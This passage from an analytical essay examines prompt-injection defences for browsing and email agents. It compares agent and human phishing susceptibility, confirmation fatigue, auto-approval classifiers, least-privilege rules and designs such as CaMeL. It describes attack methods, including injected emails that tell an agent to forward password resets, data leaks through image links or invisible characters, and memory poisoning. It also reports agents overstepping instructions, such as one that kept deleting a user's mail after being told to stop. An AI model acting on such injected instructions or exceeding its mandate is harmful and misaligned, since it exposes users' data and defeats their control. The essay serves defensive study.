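The companies could answer most of this from their own records by publishing how many serious injections their agents encounter per million pages and emails, and how many succeed. Many attempts with few successes would show that the defences work, provided the company can recognise the successes. Few attempts would mean that attackers haven't yet tested the defences much. Both OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor real use. Anthropic trains Claude on the successful attacks it finds there, so it has presumably seen some, though it doesn't say how many or whether they hurt anyone.

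An independent auditor could estimate how many hijackings go unreported by examining a random sample of agent sessions and checking how many of the hijackings it found had been reported by users. If the auditor found 40 and users had reported two of them, only about 5% of hijackings would be reaching the company through complaints, and probably fewer would reach the public. A random sample might have to be enormous to catch even one hijacking, so the auditor would probably also need to oversample suspicious-looking sessions and correct for the oversampling.

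Outsiders could run a smaller check without the companies' help. They could give email agents mailboxes filled with believable messages, including fake passwords that raise an alarm when anyone tries to use them. To attract real attackers, the addresses would have to circulate as ordinary ones do. An alarm from a mailbox whose agent had reported nothing unusual would be direct evidence of hidden theft. A long period without alarms across thousands of mailboxes would be much better evidence of safety than the present lack of complaints, though it would not rule out attacks on selected people.

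Tracking attacks as a product gains users would also help. If serious attempts per user stay flat while the number of users grows tenfold, low popularity probably wasn't what kept attackers away. If attempts per user climb steeply, a first year with few attacks is very weak evidence of the risk to later customers.

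## Is it enough for an agent to be no easier to fool than a person?

Attacks on agents may still be rare, but phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, are common. Staff fall for them, and employers give staff email accounts anyway. A defender of release can therefore argue that an agent doesn't have to resist every attack, and that giving it a person's work adds no new risk if attackers fool it no more often than they fool that person.

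OpenAI comes close to this argument with its goal of an agent that users can trust like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whom some callers will try to mislead. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such manipulation better than a person, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. It doesn't claim that its present agents meet the human standard, or that meeting it would be enough. The standard is attractive because people could test whether an agent meets it, while the demand it replaces is impossible to meet.

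The argument assumes that the agent replaces the person. If an agent and its user both read the same inbox, the attacker has two targets. If each has an independent 5% chance of falling for a message, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. An agent that screened the mail and warned its user could lower the risk instead.

### How often people fall for phishing

The best figures on how often people are fooled come from employers who send their staff fake phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The trial covered 19,789 employees, who received one fake email in each of eight months of 2023. Those who clicked the link failed and saw one of four kinds of training page, depending on their group, or only an error message if they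 were in the control group. The published counts imply that staff clicked on about 13% of the emails. By the end, 56% of them had clicked at least once.

The click rate depended heavily on the lure. Only 1.82% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.80% clicked on one about vacation policy and 27.65% on one about the dress code. Many people recognise password warnings as an old trick, whereas a change to the vacation rules looks like ordinary office mail and affects the reader personally. That is probably only part of the explanation, because just 7.62% clicked on an email about enrolling for benefits, which is a similar subject.

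Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each eight fake emails. Staff clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32.1% of staff clicked at least once. On 4.14% of the emails, they went on to do something dangerous, such as typing in a password. Two-thirds of the staff saw a warning above each fake email, which lowered the overall click rate. They clicked about 3.5% of the time, while staff who saw no warning clicked about 10% of the time. People who used a computer mainly for one specialised program, such as shop staff at a till, were easier to fool than people who rarely used a computer.

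Industry figures are even further apart. KnowBe4 (2026), which sells anti-phishing training, estimates that 33.2% of untrained employees are likely to engage with a malicious email. For the same year, Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* quotes a median click rate of 1.4% from the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The figures measure different things, since KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) can count opening a message as a failure and its 33.2% covers only people without training. The medium also matters. Verizon (2026) found a median click rate 40% higher for lures sent by phone, including voice calls and texts.

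"No easier to fool than a person" could therefore mean a failure rate of 1% or 31%. An agent that fell for 5% of phishing emails would be worse than the San Diego staff at spotting the password message and far better at spotting the vacation one. Comparing rates from separate studies is also misleading. For example, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of roughly 9% to 20% with rates of more than 97% for email agents, but the agents failed that often only when the researchers had tuned the agents' standing instructions to make them fail.

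### People and agents on the same websites

A few studies have tested people and agents on the same deceptions. They mostly use dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for express delivery.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) includes 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 from real ones. On the artificial sites, dark patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time and on six agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time. On the real sites, the rate was 33.4% for people and 55.0% to 71.4% for agents. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the artificial sites, people and agents completed nearly every task, so the agents weren't simply bad at using websites. The gap was widest for claims about what other customers were doing, which swayed people 17.7% of the time and every agent at least 60% of the time.

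In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) got a different result. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live shopping and service websites and had 29 people and five agents carry out ordinary tasks on them. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no statistically detectable difference overall. Both did worst with hidden fees, preselected options and confusing wording. Of the 29 people, 25 thought the dark patterns were part of the original websites, so they were probably behaving naturally.

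The two studies may disagree because of how they made their dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues tried each artificial design on an agent and used the result to make the design harder, which would tend to produce designs that work on agents. But that can't explain the gap on real websites. Guo and colleagues had few participants, so their study could have missed a moderate difference. Most of those participants were young and well educated, and older shoppers might have done worse.

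If better models were easier to fool, that would count against OpenAI's prediction about very intelligent ones, but the evidence is mixed. Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models, and models that reason for longer, were more susceptible. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) also found the higher-performing agents most vulnerable. But among the four models that Cuvin and colleagues ran with identical software, GPT-5 fell for the artificial designs least often and the older GPT-4o most often.

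Newer models still fall for frauds aimed at people. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents based on six current models to shop, book and invest on them. Depending on the model, the agents completed the fraudulent transaction on 11% to 35% of the sites. One paid a $150 deposit to a private landlord although the page said the money would not count towards the rental. The agents could often recognise the fraud. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified 98% of the scam sites when asked to judge them, yet it failed most often of the six when given an ordinary task. Some agents noted a warning sign but carried on, treating the user's request as permission to accept the site's terms. The researchers tested no people, so the study can't show whether the agents' users would have done better.

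None of these three studies tested prompt injection, and it is hard to see how a study could fairly compare people and agents on it. A person can't obey instructions hidden in a page's code because the browser never displays them. Few people would obey a Reddit post that told them to publish their bank number on their next visit. In an example from the University of Washington, an agent might resist such a post at first but act on it later, after storing the instruction in its memory and losing track of its source. The university's David Kohlbrenner said agents remain open to attacks "that human users wouldn't fall for".

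The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams on similar grounds. OpenAI replies, in effect, that injections and scams are becoming more alike, because the most effective injections it sees now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. It reproduces one email that poses as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and tells the reader's "assistant tool" that the tool has full authorisation to submit an employee's details.

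OpenAI may be right about the trend, but attackers can use either method. *ScamWorld* shows that agents fall for frauds written for people, and agents also face injections. A company that found its agent as good as its staff at spotting phishing emails would have measured only part of the agent's risk.

### Ten thousand people and ten thousand copies

Even if an agent's average failure rate across all kinds of attack matched that of people, its failures could be distributed very differently.

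Imagine that 10,000 people receive a message and each has an independent 5% chance of falling for it. On average 500 will, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of

√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22

The number of victims will therefore nearly always be between about 430 and 570. If the message instead goes to 10,000 copies of one agent that all respond the same way, with a 5% chance of falling for it, the average is still 500. But there will be no victims 95% of the time and 10,000 victims the other 5%.

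Real cases fall in between. People's failures aren't fully independent, since a good lure makes everyone more likely to be fooled, but even the vacation email failed with about seven in ten recipients. Copies of an agent don't behave identically either, because their users ask for different things and models' outputs are partly random. The restructuring email worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests with one particular user request.

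Even a slight tendency to fail together matters. If N copies each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

√(N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ])

If 10,000 copies of an agent each have a 5% chance of being fooled, and their failures have a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the number fooled is about 219, ten times the figure for independent people with the same failure rate. A bank's fraud team that can cope with 500 cases spread over a year might not cope with several thousand in one morning.

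Each user's risk is 5% in either case, so correlation alone is no reason to refuse an agent. Correlation becomes a reason when the attacker can test messages on his own copy of the agent and send only one that works, which raises his expected number of victims from 500 to 10,000. Phishers who target people also learn from experience, but they can't practise on a copy of their victim. An agent could therefore match people when tested on randomly selected messages and still do far worse against an attacker who had prepared.

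### After the first victim

In a large organisation, somebody usually notices a phishing campaign. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about 10% of the reports of fake phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery. They estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, at least one would very probably report it within five minutes, early enough for the company to warn or protect many of the others. Over five months, staff reports exposed 252 large real campaigns.

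Those alarms come mostly from people who weren't fooled. Only 6% of the employees who did something dangerous reported the email immediately. If an attack fools every copy of an agent, there may be nobody left to raise the alarm. Where agents go through unread mail at a set hour, thousands of copies could also act on the same message before anyone has read a report.

An attack that fools only some copies of an agent is easier to catch, and agents could be better than people at catching it. In *ScamWorld*, the agents avoided the fraud and warned the user on 65% to 81% of the scam sites. A company that collected such warnings centrally from all its users could block a site or a message within seconds, but it would have to keep false alarms from blocking honest businesses.

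An employee who falls for a phishing email can explain what happened, and the employer can retrain or discipline them. The prospect of consequences may also make people more careful. Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment by Lain's group in which emails warning staff of consequences for failing future tests helped as much as training, although the emails may have worked just by reminding staff about phishing. An agent has no job to lose. Its maker could face consequences instead, but Anthropic and Google say that users are responsible for what the agent does.

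### What agents do better

People get tired, hurry and click from habit. In the *SusBench* interviews, participants described glancing at pop-ups and dismissing them by reflex. An agent doesn't get bored by repetitive work, and it can read the small print every time.

People are also hard to train. At UC San Diego Health, the failure rate of trained staff was only 1.7 percentage points below the control group's, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. In Lain and colleagues' study, staff who were sent to a voluntary training page after a mistake clicked more often than those who weren't. KnowBe4 claims much better results, with failure rates falling 87% after a year of training, though it gives the figure as 79% in the title of its announcement. Ho and colleagues argue that such results mean little without an untrained control group, since a lure that is easier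 to spot can alone lower the failure rate.

OpenAI could retrain the Atlas agent and send the new version to every user, which could fix a shared weakness in all copies at once. This is an advantage over a workforce, whose members have to learn one at a time. It helps most when the company finds an attack before criminals use it widely, but a fix for one attack may do little against the next.

Matching the average person isn't enough for a product with millions of users. A company that wants to rely on the human standard would have to let testers practice their attacks on its agent, include attacks that only work on machines, and estimate losses on a very bad day as well as an average one.

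OpenAI's example of a customer service worker suggests another standard. The employer expects customers to deceive some workers, so it caps the refunds each worker can give. If all 10,000 workers were likely to believe the same lie on the same morning, the employer would presumably set a much lower cap.

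## Can asking the user to confirm actions make an agent safe?

Browsing and email agents ask the user to approve certain steps before taking them, so an attacker has to get past both the agent and the user. Similarly, an employer can require a manager's signature on large refunds, so that fooling the worker isn't enough.

### When agents ask

Google and OpenAI design their agents to ask the user before sending email, and OpenAI's agents also ask before completing a purchase. Claude in Chrome asks before it opens a financial site and before certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. For other actions, Anthropic by default leaves approval to its action classifier, which can block a step or pause for the user. Users who want to review every action can switch to "Manually approve".

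The user typically sees a description of the proposed step and can allow or refuse it. Some products also offer to remember the answer. OpenAI's custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs, let users share a piece of data once or always, or refuse once. Users can't refuse permanently, according to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

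### What has to go right

A request stops an attack only if the software recognises the step as dangerous, the display shows what is dangerous about it, and the user looks, understands and refuses. If s, d and r are the chances of each, given that the one before has happened, then

P(attack stopped) = s × d × r

With each at 80%, requests would stop only about half of all attacks.

Recognizing which actions need confirmation is difficult because a tool's technical name often doesn't reveal what it does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to label tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated rules forbidding each kind of action, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered this only to 11%, because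 the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate for ordinary ones may be lower.

Ordinary code must also hold the action until the user answers, because telling the model to ask first isn't enough. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

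Even an enforced confirmation request can leave out the detail that matters. If a forged invoice gives the attacker's account number, a request that shows only the usual supplier's name and the usual amount will look right. The user would need to see that the account number had changed since the last payment.

A hijacked agent might also mislead the user about the action it wants confirmed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company hides the agent's own messages from the classifier that checks its actions, in case the agent talks the classifier into a bad decision. Those messages could persuade a user too. It would be safer for ordinary code to copy the recipient, the amount and the full message from the action itself into the confirmation request.

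Users may still misjudge a clear request. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question warned that this might happen. When participants wrongly thought the unneeded data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even when they correctly judged it unnecessary, they shared it about 38% of the time. They were more careful with very sensitive data, and withheld their Social Security number in 46.3% of cases where the task required it. No real data was at stake, so people might be more cautious with their own assistant.

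### How people respond to repeated warnings

Confirmation fatigue means that people pay less attention to confirmation requests as they see more of them. Much of the evidence comes from older research on security warnings, where the results are mixed and do not support the popular belief that everyone clicks through every warning.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what people did after more than 25 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. The table shows how often they continued anyway. An SSL warning means the browser could not verify a site's identity.

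| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox users heeded more than nine in ten malware and phishing warnings, so warnings can protect most of the people who see them. Those warnings were nearly always correct, whereas SSL warnings often appeared only because a server was badly configured. Firefox also remembered which sites a user had accepted, while Chrome repeated its SSL warning on every visit.

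The most common SSL error in Chrome made up 56% of SSL warnings. People clicked through it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, which made up 17.6% of warnings. They also dismissed the most common error faster. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, though the errors also differ in other ways.

An agent's confirmation requests are more like SSL warnings than malware warnings, because nearly all of them are about harmless steps towards something the user wants. Refusing one may also leave the user's task unfinished.

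Adding clicks and explanations to browser warnings didn't work. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to get past, but 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" explanation for only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Technical skill didn't seem to protect people either. Linux users, who probably know more about computers than most, ignored Firefox's phishing warnings 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users.

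Brain imaging suggests that people start to tune out warnings very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Many of the same researchers then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days for *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues). Each participant saw 40 warnings four times a day and rated how severe they were. On average, their eyes fixed on parts of an image 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

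Half of the warnings changed in appearance, such as by turning red, growing or jiggling, and people tuned these out more slowly. Few users face 160 warnings a day, so the researchers also ran a three-week experiment on people's phones, with fewer than five warnings a day. People heeded standard warnings much less as the weeks passed, but kept heeding the changing ones at a high rate. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that varying the design led people to heed warnings "20 percent more of the time". Varying an agent's requests might likewise keep users looking at them, but it wouldn't help users tell a malicious request from a harmless one.

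### What agents' users approve

The best data on how often users approve an agent's actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

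Whether confirmation protects users depends on how often they refuse dangerous requests, which an overall approval rate doesn't show. People who approve 97% of requests may still be reading them. If only one request in 5,000 is malicious, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.98% of all requests.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

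The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through warnings. A dangerous command is also probably harder to recognise than an email to the wrong person. Users of browsing agents may therefore do better than 13.6%, but the setting alone can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

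### One malicious request every 125 days

Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day and one in 5,000 is malicious. Both figures are invented. A malicious request then arrives on average every

5,000 ÷ 40 = 125 days

If the request shows the danger clearly and a user who reads it will refuse, the user approves an attack every 125 ÷ (1 − r) days on average, where r is the chance that the user still reads the request.

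| Chance that the user reads | Average time between approved attacks | Chance of approving at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,250 days | 25% |
| 50% | 250 days | 77% |
| 13.6% | 145 days | 92% |
| 5% | 132 days | 94% |
| 0% | 125 days | 95% |

Confirmation requests substantially protect a user who reads nine in ten of them, but at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, they make almost no difference over a year.

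Careful reading also takes time. Participants in Yan's study who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, 40 requests a day would take more than five minutes, or about 11 hours for each malicious request that arrived. Skimming may be reasonable when malicious requests are this rare, especially if the likely loss is small. It is unreasonable if one approval could empty a bank account, but the user gets no warning when such a request arrives.

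### Harm that needs no request

Some attacks never trigger a confirmation request because each step looks routine. Loading a web address or filling in a form can send stolen data to an attacker, even though neither is a purchase or an email. The attack on Atlas described earlier used a form this way.

Confirmation requests can also miss attacks that work through the agent's memory. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* summarises work by Gadgil and colleagues, who planted injections in the memory files of several agents. Some worked both in the current session and in later ones. If the agent asks only about a later purchase, the user may have no way to tell that a stranger influenced it weeks before.

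If an agent asked for confirmation before every page load and every note, it would ask hundreds of times a day, and its user would soon stop reading the requests. Page loads and notes need limits that don't depend on the user's attention, such as restrictions on what the agent can access or where it can send data.

### Asking less often, or earlier

If too many confirmation requests wear people out, a company could have its agent ask only about the riskiest steps. This can help even if the software misses some of them. Suppose a user who is asked about every step catches 13.6% of attacks. If a filter flags four in five dangerous steps, and the user catches half of those because there are fewer requests to review, 40% of attacks are stopped (0.8 × 0.5).

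Better wording and design can help too. After Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

Yan's study suggests that modestly reducing the number of confirmation requests may not be enough for users to catch unrequested actions reliably. It had 113 participants from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or block every action, and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

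The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short for much fatigue to develop. Some participants probably thought the extra actions were useful, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The study involved no attacker, and people may be less willing to approve forwarding their tax documents to a stranger, although an attacker has an incentive to make such a request look as useful as the airport call.

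A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved about two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Yan had added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less secure than a fully randomised one. The group's choices still show that people who can set firm rules may not do so.

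Wu and colleagues propose that software learn from users' past decisions instead of asking each time. Their model predicted participants' choices about sharing data with 85.1% accuracy. This could save people many interruptions, but if they overshare, a model that accurately predicts their choices will overshare too.

Approving a plan before the agent starts may work better than approving each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to give plans more thought. But they may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

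One advantage of plans is that the agent can write them before it reads any untrusted content. If ordinary code then prevents the agent from adding steps, instructions injected through an email can't add a bank transfer. They could still corrupt the details of an approved step. Plans also work badly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read the content. A plan to "deal with my unread mail" would have to permit so much that the user's approval would provide little protection.

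### Letting a model approve

Anthropic increasingly has a model approve actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this as a research preview and explained that frequent approvals kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode became Claude Code's default on several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would soon make it the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

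The approving model receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Like Chrome's critic, it doesn't receive the pages the agent has read. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the second check reduced the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions.

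In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks for some code to be tidied up, for example, hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten. This problem could be worse for an email agent, since a user who asks it to sort out an inbox may seem to have consented to almost anything.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode did much better than people on the dangerous commands, blocking 937 of the 1,053. The human testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so asking them to review everything it allowed would have raised the total only to 943. This is good evidence that routine approvals add little to a competent automatic check, at least for programmers' commands.

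Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because another model judged the harm.

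A model that approves actions in the user's place has the same weaknesses in every copy, as the agent does, so an attack that fools one copy can fool them all. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a model, got perfect scores in some injection tests, but mostly against attacks written for other models or without auto mode in place. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. That seems a sensible use of human attention, because a request that follows repeated blocks is a sign that something is wrong.

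### Protection or blame?

Confirmation prevents some harm because the user knows things that no classifier can reliably infer, such as whether he meant to resign. If the agent in OpenAI's demonstration had shown its user the resignation letter and the chief executive's address before sending it, most people would presumably have refused. Confirmation requests work best when they are rare and the harm is obvious from what they show.

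Clicking to confirm also creates a record that appears to show consent. In Yan's study, 148 unrequested actions went ahead under the rules that participants had set, and participants had approved 133 of them. In a company's log, nearly all of these would look like the user's own decisions. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, even though the third group was the least protected. Users' sense of control is therefore a poor test of whether a confirmation system works.

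Anthropic acknowledges that frequent permission prompts burden users with reviewing actions, and its auto mode removes much of that burden. But Anthropic still holds users responsible for what Claude does in the browser, including actions they never saw. Making users bear the loss seems hard to justify when the company's own software approved the action.

When the user approved the action, it would be fairer to assign blame according to whether a typical person would have caught the danger. Companies can measure this by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and they can publish how many people refuse it. If most attentive users would have refused, the company has some grounds for blaming a user who approved. When 86% of paid professionals approve a clearly dangerous command, the company should expect its customers to do the same and design the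 product accordingly.

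## How far does limiting an agent's access reduce the danger?

A company that can't count on its model or its users to stop every attack can still limit what a fooled agent can do. Security engineers call this least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. David C suggests assuming that an attacker who injects instructions into the agent can use its tools as if he had direct access to them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he thinks the system may be a bad use for a language model.

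Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues say in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably meet this standard with the current kind of language model, so they ask what useful work more restricted agents could do.

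### Dangerous combinations of powers

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) warns against giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, all together. An attacker can tell such an agent to collect the private data and send it to him. An email agent usually has all three, since the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send mail. In Willison's example, a stranger's message asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails and then delete them. Even if the agent couldn't send mail, it could still leak data through web addresses.

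Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a message or placing an order. A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context, though this helps little if the injection persists in its memory. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants a person to supervise the agent, or some other reliable check on it.

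The trifecta covers only data theft, whereas Meta's rule also covers harmful actions. Willison welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). But the rule is also more permissive, because it lets an agent keep all three properties if someone approves its actions. Meta admits that this can fail when users approve actions without checking them.

Willison soon added the objection that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe, though an agent with that combination can do harm even without private data. The resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, for example, contained no stolen data. How far this counts against the rule depends on what Meta means by a "sensitive system". If the user's email account counts as one, the agent that sent the letter broke the rule. If only the stored messages count, an agent that could send mail but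 not search the mailbox would satisfy the rule and could still resign on the user's behalf.

David C quotes a stricter rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can write to the user but can't search the user's mail or send messages from the user's account, so an agent reading the stranger's email couldn't either. This addresses the confused deputy problem because the agent no longer has privileges the stranger lacks. The rule is hard to apply when an agent reads several people's messages together. Presumably the agent would keep only the privileges those people all share, which in an ordinary inbox would be almost none.

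### One email agent, one power at a time

An email agent might be able to read incoming mail, search the mailbox, and send, move, or delete messages. The table shows what happens if its maker removes only one of these abilities.

| Power removed | Attacks that end | Attacks that remain | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | Injections sent directly by strangers | Injections from a trusted sender's hijacked account, or in text that a trusted sender forwards | Handling new enquiries; summarising the whole inbox |
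| Searching the mailbox | Theft of older mail | Messages sent in the user's name; deletion of new mail | Replies that draw on earlier mail |
| Sending | Automatic forwarding to a thief; resignation letters; phishing of colleagues | False summaries; altered drafts; deletion of mail | Unattended replies and notices |
| Moving and deleting | Hiding a bill or a security alert | Theft and unwanted messages | Archiving and clearing out the inbox |

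Removing the agent's ability to send email would probably reduce its usefulness least, since it can still write drafts for the user to check. Willison argues that, for agents in general, the route by which data leaves is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict. Meta suggests a milder version that also lets the agent write to trusted recipients without approval. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if a hijacked agent can email people within the user's own organisation, it could still ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert.

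Blocking every way an agent can leak data is harder than removing its ability to send messages to outsiders. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, where agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could contain an image stored on an attacker's server. When the user opened the email, the request for the image could carry data to the attacker, including links for downloading the user's files.

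A draft can leak data too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stranger's email that gets the assistant to hide private information in its reply using invisible characters. The user approves what looks like a polite answer. Ordinary code could strip out those characters, but private facts in the visible text would be harder to catch if the user didn't know they were private.

Some tasks inherently conflict with these rules. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the agent to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, based on recent emails. This requires the agent to read a stranger's text, search private mail and send some of it out. The privilege-drop rule would forbid the task, and the Rule of Two would require supervision.

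### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An agent can keep more of its powers if its design controls what untrusted text is able to influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs:

- **Action selector:** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A hostile email can't reach it, but it can't summarise an email either.
- **Plan, then execute:** The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted.
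- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If the task is to collect invoices, a hostile file can at worst get itself counted as one.
- **Dual LLM:** One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools. The planning model handles the result as a placeholder, which ordinary software fills in later.
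- **Code, then execute:** The planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives.
- **Context minimisation:** The software removes the user's request from the model's context once the model has acted on it. This mainly guards against hostile text in the request itself, such as something the user has pasted in.

The best-known example of "code, then execute" is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

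1. A privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to John Doe.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs a model to interpret the calendar entries, it uses a quarantined model with no tools.
3. The software labels each piece of data with its origin, and keeps the labels as later steps copy or combine the data.
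4. Before using a tool, the software checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy could forbid sending mail to an address that came from a calendar entry.

An injection in the calendar can't make the agent forward the mailbox to a stranger, because the program has no step that does this, but the injection can still change the contents of the email to the boss.

### What the designs cost in tests

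*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 34.7% to 0.3% of test cases. But it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 63.2% to 28.1%. CaMeL was the most effective defence in the study overall, but it also reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models.

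Some of this loss comes from having to write the program in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, whereas CaMeL's planner has to know the structure beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed detailed descriptions of every tool's output to be reasonably useful, and treats writing them as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a mailbox, where every message has a sender, a date and a body. It is less convincing for a browsing agent, since websites have no common format and change without notice. CaMeL also runs significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

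Other designs reduced the agent's usefulness much less in Ma and colleagues' tests. Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit a policy based on the user's request, and can update the policy as the task proceeds. It lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of adaptive attacks got past it, compared with 52.4% when the agent had no defence. ROPE accepts a sensitive detail, such as a payee, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. It also lowered task completion by at most 7 points. Four of the *AutoDojo* researchers helped invent ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

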